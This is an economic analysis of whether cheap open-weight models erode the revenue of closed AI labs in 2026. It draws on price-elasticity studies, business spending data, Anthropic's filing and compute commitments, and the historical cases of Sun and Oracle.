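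The estimate also measures only how one host's sales respond to its own price, whereas the labs' revenue depends on how total sales respond when all hosts cut prices. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 tokens. If one cuts its price by 10% and sells 11 more tokens, 8 of them taken from the other host, its own elasticity is 1.1. If both cut their prices by 10%, neither takes sales from the other, and each sells only 3 more tokens, so the elasticity of the whole market is 0.3.

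For this reason, Demirer and colleagues conclude that the market's elasticity is substantially below their estimate and that lower prices don't raise total spending in the short run. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many requests, partly by price, so some of the measured response doesn't come from customers' decisions.

The method doesn't work for closed models, because all sellers of a closed model charge nearly the same price and seldom change it. Weighted by use, closed models' prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open models. The preferred estimate therefore comes entirely from open models, and applying it to Claude or GPT requires assuming that their customers are about as sensitive to price as open models' customers.

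Two other analyses of OpenRouter's data gave different results. *State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens, found that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. This estimate compares different models, so it has the same problem as the 0.55 figure and is probably much too low. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by Whoisnnamdi, found an elasticity of almost exactly 1 and called price competition zero-sum. Price explained only 18% of the variation in a model's token volume, so customers were mostly reacting to other things.

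None of these studies covers much of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that OpenRouter accounts for just under 1% of all spending on running models. OpenRouter's users can switch between models and hosts more easily than a bank or an insurer can, so businesses that don't use it probably respond less to small price differences.

Over a year or more, though, customers may respond much more strongly to price cuts than they do over days. A firm can't automate its invoices within days of a price cut. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports that large fixed costs drive firms' decisions to automate. If a project needs $200,000 of engineering and $20,000 a year in tokens, a 41% price cut saves $8,200 a year, which will rarely decide whether the firm goes ahead. But the firm may still build the system for other reasons, and when it finishes a year later, cheaper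 tokens will let it use the system more freely. Demirer and colleagues accept that year-on-year price declines may have caused much of the growth in token use, even though day-to-day declines had little effect.

Customers can also spend their savings on better models instead of more tokens. This can keep up revenue per token without any rise in volume. On OpenRouter in 2025, the price of any given level of capability fell quickly, but customers kept moving to more capable models, so the average price paid stayed near $1 per million input tokens. The 41% fall on Ramp suggests that trading up no longer made up for cheaper models in 2026, at least among American businesses.

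### Do cheap models bring in new work?

A cheap model that mostly attracts new work harms the labs much less than one that takes over existing work. Demirer and colleagues tested which of these happens by tracking the most popular models on OpenRouter for 20 days before and after several major releases.

Cheap releases mostly added to total use. When Google launched the fast and inexpensive Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, total token use rose in step with use of the new model. In late August, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a very large share within a week, partly because it was free in a popular coding app. But use of Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps the leading coding model at the time, stayed on its earlier trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did take over existing use, but almost all of it came from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

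The MIT FutureTech workshop summary says more generally that demand for new models rarely comes from other developers' users. The summary relies on research by Fradkin and his coauthors, so it isn't independent confirmation.

These cases suggest that the labs' loss is well below the upper limit calculated for Vercel's gateway, which assumed that every open token had replaced a closed one. They don't show that cheap models make up for the loss. For that, Claude's use would have had to grow faster after Grok's launch, but it stayed on its old trend. Both cheap models were also closed, so open-weight models may have a different effect. A developer who brought existing work to OpenRouter to try Grok would be mistaken for new demand, and the 20-day window would miss anyone who took three months to move from Claude to Grok.

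More recent evidence suggests that open-weight models are replacing closed ones in at least one part of the market. Among consumer-facing products on Vercel's gateway, Google lost tokens while DeepSeek gained them. DeepSeek's models cost less than Gemini's cheap models, so customers who had chosen the Gemini models for their price had little reason to stay.

The offset also requires firms to use both open and closed models. In June 2025, most Microsoft Azure customers that used several models did more than 90% of their work with one, a pattern Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. By 2026, nearly all users of open-model platforms on Ramp were also paying a closed lab. That makes an offset possible, but it is still unknown whether these firms spend more with the closed labs than they would have if they had never tried an open model.

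### The labs' revenue in 2026

Anthropic's stock-market filing gives its revenue by quarter:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Increase on previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.72 billion | | |
| Second | $11.56 billion | $6.84 billion | 144% |
| Third | $16.96 billion | $5.40 billion | 47% |

SaaStr calculated the first quarter's figure by subtraction, and it matches the $4.73 billion in investor documents that Fortune (2026) reported in August. Third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of the same quarter in 2025. Percentage growth normally falls after a company has more than doubled its revenue, because the same dollar increase is a smaller part of a larger total. The smaller dollar increase is a clearer sign of a slowdown.

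Annualized revenue shows when the slowdown happened. Anthropic calculates it by adding 13 times its usage fees from the last 28 days to 12 times its monthly subscription fees, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026). The figure for the end of 2025 comes from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026).

| Date | Anthropic's annualized revenue | Average increase per month since previous date |
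|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | $7.6 billion |
| End of July | $65 billion | $9 billion |
| End of September | about $71 billion | $3 billion |
| End of October | about $81 billion | $10 billion |

Growth dropped to a third of its earlier pace in August and September, but October's increase was the largest in the table. Part of that increase may not last, because a few busy weeks can raise a 28-day figure a lot. Ehsan notes that the figure can also include money from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its rules. According to the filing, growth in annualized revenue will slow, possibly sharply.

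Even after October's jump, the next quarterly increase could be smaller than the last. If Anthropic's annualized revenue stayed at $81 billion through December, its fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20 billion, only $3 billion more than in the third. To add another $5.40 billion, it would need an annualized rate averaging about $89 billion over the quarter.

OpenAI has published less. The Next Web reported in November that the company took in about $10 billion in the third quarter. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters, which would put the second at roughly $6.7 billion. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the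 same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own target. Landymore and Forlini both rely on the same Wall Street Journal report and its anonymous sources.

OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue can grow even if its annualized rate stays flat. At $50 billion a year, it earns $12.5 billion a quarter, 25% more than in the third quarter, because the rate was lower for much of that quarter. If the rate stays at $50 billion, quarterly revenue will stop growing in the first quarter of 2027.

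The two companies' totals aren't directly comparable because they count partners' sales differently. Each company's growth is still informative as long as its counting method and the share of its sales that comes through partners stay the same.

### How much open models had to do with it

Open models did not make either lab's quarterly revenue fall, at least up to the autumn of 2026, so the record rules out the simplest version of the threat. It can't rule out that both labs would have earned much more without open models, though several other things could also have slowed their growth.

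SaaStr reports that Ramp's economist Kharazian mainly blames falling prices for Anthropic's slowdown. Anthropic's effective price on Ramp fell by 22% between August 1 and early September, so it needed to sell 28% more tokens to earn the same revenue. Its annualized revenue rose by about 9% between the end of July and the end of September. If the price drop on Ramp applied to all of Anthropic's sales, its customers were using about 40% more tokens after two months (1.09 / 0.78).

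Those two numbers imply an elasticity of about 1.35 only if the price cut caused all of the growth in usage. Anthropic's usage had been growing quickly before prices fell, so some of the extra tokens would have come anyway. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price cut would have added only about 13% to usage, and the rest would have been ordinary growth. In that case, ordinary growth would have hidden the revenue lost to lower prices, whereas at 1.35 the usage added by the price cut would have made up for the loss. Total revenue and average prices alone can't show which happened.

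Anthropic's own models may also have contributed to the slowdown. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also writes that some observers attributed the slowdown to the season. In late October, before Anthropic published that month's figure, he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and the October figure supports that expectation.

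The timing makes open models a poor explanation for most of the summer slowdown. Their share of tokens on Vercel's gateway kept rising into October, yet Anthropic's annualized revenue grew more in October than in August and September combined. If open models had been the main cause, growth should have slowed further in October. Open models could still have held revenue down by a similar amount in all three months, which would not show up as a change in growth.

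OpenAI's stall is also hard to blame mainly on open models, because Anthropic competed with the same models and kept growing in October. The reported explanation is the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Some early testers disliked it, and one recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding. Forlini also lists Amazon's first open model, Ergo, among OpenAI's new competitors, but Amazon released it in December, after the two flat months.

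However, OpenAI may be more exposed to open models than Anthropic is, which weakens the comparison between the labs. Its average token is much cheaper, perhaps because more of its sales are for routine work. Landymore reports that insiders attribute OpenAI's flat revenue to customers not raising their spending. Customers could have used more tokens at lower prices within a fixed budget, or moved their additional work to Anthropic, Google or an open model. OpenAI's token counts could distinguish between these two explanations, but only its customers' records would show where any additional work went.

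## How long growth can protect the labs

AI spending by American businesses on Ramp rose by 1.65% in October 2026. If spending kept growing at that rate, it would be 22% higher after a year, and closed labs would earn less than before if their share fell from 90% to below 74%. On Vercel's gateway, closed models' share of spending fell from about 96% to 86% in two months. In a market growing by 1.65% a month, that drop would have cut closed developers' revenue by about 7%.

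So the growth reply works only if the market expands much faster than Ramp's did in October. Supporters expect that growth because AI is still new to most firms. The labs can sell to firms that don't yet pay for AI, sell more to those that do, or find new kinds of work for AI to do.

### Firms that don't pay yet

Kharazian reports that 56.8% of businesses on Ramp paid for AI in October, up one percentage point from September. At that pace, it would take more than three and a half years for the rest to start paying. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* says the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%", which is hard to reconcile with 56.8% unless the larger share includes firms that use AI without paying a developer. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's index leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software,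 so some of the remaining 43% may already have as much AI as they want.

Firms that do not yet pay for AI are also unlikely to become large customers soon. Adoption is highest in finance and the information sector, which includes software, and lowest in construction, hotels and restaurants, where fewer employees write code. The median firm on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm among the top 1% of spenders spends $10,200. SaaStr calculates from September's figures that about 600 median firms would together spend as much as one top-1% firm of the same size.

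### More tokens for almost the same money

Existing customers are using much more AI but hardly paying more for it. In October, businesses on Ramp spent 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens and 0.5% more on Anthropic's. The average price of a token fell by 21% over roughly the same period. These figures imply that businesses bought about 28% more tokens for about 1% more money.

Goldman Sachs found a similar pattern over a longer period. It estimated in September that demand for tokens had grown about 18-fold since December, but that demand for the most profitable frontier models had grown only half as fast, 华尔街见闻 reports. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, suspects that demand for computing is unlimited only when computing is almost free.

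Ramp's figures for October don't match the labs' own, though. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by about 14% that month, from $71 billion to $81 billion, while its token sales on Ramp barely moved. OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed flat, while its token sales on Ramp grew faster than Anthropic's. Anthropic may have grown mostly through foreign customers and cloud marketplaces, which Ramp misses, or a few busy weeks may have inflated its annualized figure.

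Ramp's data are therefore better for learning where the growth comes from than for estimating how fast the labs are growing. If Anthropic's figure better represents the whole market, the labs can lose share for much longer before their revenue falls.

### From programmers to support staff

In November, Ramp began to break down AI spending by department. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Their spending was below its summer peak, although they were using more AI. Customer support's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, possibly because firms were installing customer service chatbots. Executives were also spending somewhat more.

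The rise in customer support spending is good evidence that businesses are finding new uses for AI, but support is still too small to replace engineering as the source of growth. If all other spending stayed flat, support spending would have to reach two and a half times its October level to raise total spending by a fifth. Kharazian doubts that support alone can produce very large gains for OpenAI and Anthropic.

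Open models also compete well in support work, because most mistakes are easy to fix. Kharazian expects these uses to rely on cheaper and faster models than Opus or Astra. Those could still be closed models, such as OpenAI's Luna, but if many firms choose open ones, the market will grow without adding much to the labs' revenue. Spending by new departments therefore helps the labs less than the same amount of spending by programmers.

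### One firm in a hundred

About 1% of the businesses on Ramp provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. The research firm YipitData reports that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers provided 46% of its revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier. The 80% and 46% figures differ partly because the first is for 1% of all businesses on Ramp and the second is for 1% of Anthropic's customers. According to Anthropic's filing, two unnamed customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025.

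With so much revenue coming from so few firms, the number of new customers matters very little. Suppose the labs earn $100 from businesses, of which $80 comes from the top 1%:

| What changes | Effect on the labs' business revenue |
|---|---|
| Every remaining firm starts paying and spends as much as the average customer outside the top 1% | +15% |
| The top 1% spends a fifth more | +16% |
| The top 1% moves a quarter of its spending away from the labs | −20% |
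| Every customer outside the top 1% spends five times as much | +80% |

If every business in the country became a customer, the labs would gain less revenue than if the customers they depend on most spent 20% more. If those customers moved a quarter of their spending to open models, all the other customers would have to double theirs to make up for it.

Ramp found that mainly advanced users are turning to open models, so the heaviest spenders are also the most likely to do so. The finding doesn't show how many of the top 1% use open models, or for how much of their work.

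Most of these large customers are venture-backed, so a funding shortage would hit many of them at once. Some of their investors also own part of the labs. The investment firm Coatue, for example, invested in both Anthropic and the maker of the code editor Cursor, which spends part of its money on Claude. If investors became less willing to fund such companies, the labs could lose revenue even if every customer still preferred their models.

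Monthly figures for so small a group are easy to overinterpret. Ramp first put the top 1%'s July spending at a median of $7,400 per employee, then revised it to about $8,000, and SaaStr later gave it as $9,873. These revisions are much larger than the August decline that alarmed investors. The decline did not last, and spending reached a new high of $10,200 in October. That was only 3% above the latest figure for July, which suggests that the group's spending grew much more slowly in those three months than in the spring.

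### What could speed growth up again

Most customers still spend so little on AI that the market could grow enormously if they began to use it as programmers do. According to Anthropic's filing, firms paid less than $75 a month on average for each employee who used Claude Enterprise without its coding agent, Claude Code. For the top 5% of Claude Code users, they paid about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 each. If Anthropic could build agents as useful to accountants or claims handlers as Claude Code is to programmers, it could earn far more from its existing customers.

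Anthropic has already turned many small accounts into large ones. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that 11,900 business customers each brought in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 at the end of September 2025. At least in that period, its growth came from more than a handful of very large accounts.

Agents may also be harder to replace than the models inside them. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, but that firms have built Claude Code deep into the systems they use to test and release software. Changing the model would not remove the agent from those systems. PitchBook also warns that this success could leave Anthropic with a narrow source of revenue if spending on coding leveled off.

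There is little sign so far that agents have stopped AI use from following office hours. SaaStr attributes most of the labs' revenue to a few hundred companies "with agents running around the clock". If such agents did most of the work, Sunday would account for about a seventh (14%) of the week's tokens. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of tokens on Ramp fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost exactly Sunday's share of card transactions. Ramp concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use.

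That conclusion is reasonable, but the falling Sunday share doesn't mean that agents are working less. If total use grew by more than 56%, which is likely given how fast token volumes have risen, Sunday token use rose. An agent might also work for hours without help on a Tuesday and be idle on a Sunday because nobody has given it a task. The data do rule out a large shift to agents that work continuously without employees, so the growth that some investors expect from such agents hasn't happened yet and may not.

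Stronger models could also bring growth by making new work possible. Until open models catch up, closed labs have that work to themselves. The amount they have to themselves at any time is roughly

value of the work that becomes possible each month × capability lag in months.

Suppose that every month, new closed models become able to do additional work worth $10 billion a year, and that open models can do the same work six months later. Closed labs then have $60 billion of annual sales that face no competition from open models. If progress continues at the same speed, that amount stays at $60 billion, because open models catch up on older work as fast as new work becomes possible. It grows only if progress speeds up, the lag gets longer or the new work becomes more valuable.

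Anthropic is betting on faster progress. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If the plan works, Anthropic's models could do much more work that open models can't, even if open models are only six months behind.

### Computing bills that don't depend on sales

When growth slows, a software company can usually hire fewer people and wait. Anthropic has less freedom because it signs contracts for computing power years before it knows what customers will buy. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion in October. By November 10 the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

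| Period | Commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion |

The $70.7 billion due in the first year is 87% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October. Over the following three and a quarter years, the amount due averages $117 billion a year, well above that revenue. Anthropic may not have to pay all of this, because it can cancel some contracts. Tully counts seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion and reports that 70% of that amount is non-cancellable.

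Anthropic's customers have committed to spending far less than Anthropic has. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers were contractually committed to spending about $10.8 billion in the future, less than a sixth of Anthropic's computing commitments for the year from October.

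Anthropic warns in its filing that it may have to reduce token prices and that losing demand from its largest customers could harm the business. It says that to meet its commitments, it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly".

Anthropic could have up to about $240 billion in cash and short-term investments. Tully puts the amount before its stock-market listing at $122 billion. The offering that closed on November 20 sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). A private placement took place at the same time, with a planned size of $26 billion, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provided for existing shareholders to sell some of the offered shares, and the company receives nothing from those.

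By a rough calculation, Anthropic could lose a seventh of its current revenue and still pay its bills through 2030 if it used all its cash. This assumes that it signs no further contracts, cancels none, and spends $20 billion a year on staff, cloud partners' fees and everything else besides computing. Its spending from October 2026 to the end of 2030 would then total about $537 billion. To cover this from sales alone, it would need average revenue of $126 billion a year, 56% more than October's rate. If it also used all its cash, it would need $70 billion a year.

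So a slowdown alone would not bankrupt Anthropic in the next few years. But it would leave the company little money for training better models, which would require contracts beyond those it has already signed. It would also badly hurt shareholders who bought at a price that assumes rapid growth.

Buying too little computing power is expensive too. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it rented $5 billion of capacity at short notice, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Demand exceeded its capacity that quarter, but price cuts also cost it about $600 million over the same period, about as much as the whole operating loss.

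In December 2025, Amodei said that a lab that buys too little capacity loses customers to competitors, while one that buys too much may not earn enough to pay for it. He said that Anthropic plans for demand near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so it expects actual demand to be higher about nine times out of ten. This is cautious if the company's forecasts are good, but nobody has much experience forecasting this market.

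Anthropic is also asking business customers to sign non-cancelable, multi-year contracts with minimum spending commitments in return for cheaper tokens. This makes revenue more predictable and slows any move to open models, since customers must pay the minimum even if they send the work elsewhere. But the discount means that competition reduces what Anthropic earns per token even from customers who stay.

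### Unix and Oracle

The argument that market growth can protect the labs has held up through one earlier alarm about open models. When DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in early 2025, an Axios columnist suggested it could be an "extinction-level event" for venture funds that had bet everything on frontier labs. In July 2026, Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* recalled that warning and noted that both labs had since released much stronger models and greatly increased their revenue. But eighteen months is a short test, and the market was growing unusually fast at the time.

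Business software offers longer ones. In the 1990s, companies such as Sun Microsystems sold expensive servers that ran Unix, an operating system for professional computing. Linux was a free operating system that worked much like Unix but ran on cheap standard hardware. In databases, Oracle sold the leading commercial product, while MySQL and PostgreSQL were open-source alternatives. The two companies' annual accounts show very different results:

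| Fiscal year | Sun's revenue | Oracle's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $9.8 billion | $7.1 billion |
| 2001 | $18.3 billion | $10.9 billion |
| 2005 | $11.1 billion | $11.8 billion |
| 2009 | $11.4 billion | $23.3 billion |

Sun's revenue nearly doubled in three years while Linux was spreading, then fell by 39% in four years and never returned to its peak. Oracle bought the company in 2010. In early 2001, before the decline, an investor could have argued that Linux was helping the whole market grow and doing Sun no harm.

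Linux was only one cause of Sun's decline. Sun had sold many of its servers to internet start-ups, and that market collapsed when investors stopped funding them. Customers also moved to Windows on standard hardware. According to the research firm IDC, sales of Windows servers in 2005 came to $17.7 billion, just ahead of Unix servers at $17.5 billion. Sun still failed to recover when demand for servers returned, because customers could by then buy much cheaper machines that did the same job. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on venture-backed customers, and a funding crisis could reveal a loss of market share that their growth had hidden.

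Oracle went through the same downturn, but its revenue fell by only 13% between 2001 and 2003, and by 2025 it had reached $57.4 billion. Part of this growth came from acquisitions and from renting out computing power, so the total overstates how well the database business did. Meanwhile, open-source databases became far more popular among programmers. In Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, about 49% of developers had used PostgreSQL in the past year, compared with about 10% for Oracle's database. The number of users is a poor guide to revenue, as the number of tokens is for AI models.

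The difficulty of switching explains much of the difference between the two cases. A company's Oracle database holds its records, and its other programs often contain code that works only with Oracle. Replacing the database can take years and puts the whole business at risk. Moving a program from Unix to Linux was usually easier because the two systems were similar.

A firm that sends claim summaries through a gateway can switch even more easily than Sun's customers could, since it mainly has to test the new model. A firm that has built Claude Code into all its software development looks somewhat more like an Oracle customer. The Unix precedent therefore fits the labs' token sales better, and the Oracle precedent fits their agents and office products.

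### A paid product against a free one

Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Pankaj Ghemawat studied this kind of competition in *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (2006), with Linux and Windows in mind. In their model, a profit-maximizing seller competes with a free product. Each product becomes more valuable as more people use it, for example because users write software for it.

A simplified version without this last effect shows how the seller sets its price. Suppose the paid product is better than the free one, and 100 customers value the difference at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100. The seller earns the most by charging $50. Half the customers buy, and it takes in $2,500. If the free product improves until those amounts run only from $0 to $40, the best price is $20. Half the customers still buy, but revenue drops to $1,000. The seller has kept its market share but lost 60% of its revenue, so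 the market would have to grow to two and a half times its size for the seller to earn as much as before.

When a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the seller has a reason to charge less than $50, because each customer it wins today makes the product worth more tomorrow. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat conclude that Windows keeps its lead if it starts with more users and neither side has a cost advantage, even if Linux benefits more from each additional user. That result can change if governments or large companies commit to Linux regardless of the price of Windows. AT&T's plan to run 70% of its AI work on open models is a similar commitment, though one company's plan wouldn't be enough to tip the market.

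The model probably makes the labs look safer than they are. Windows became more useful as its user base grew because thousands of companies wrote programs that ran only on Windows. Much less software depends on a particular AI model, and gateways are designed to make models interchangeable. More business customers don't directly improve the labs' models either, because the labs don't train on business customers' data by default.

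Each additional copy of Windows cost Microsoft almost nothing to produce, so it could cut its price a lot and still make money on each copy. A lab has less room to cut prices because it has to pay for computing on every token it sells. Open models also cost money to run, which helps the labs.

The comparison also leaves out the research and training that closed labs mainly rely on to improve their AI, because products in the model improve through use. A lab can pay for this work with revenue or investors' money. If it keeps a large lead, it can charge for that lead even if customers could switch at any time. But if falling prices or lost customers reduce its revenue, it has less to spend on the next model, and investors have less reason to supply the rest.
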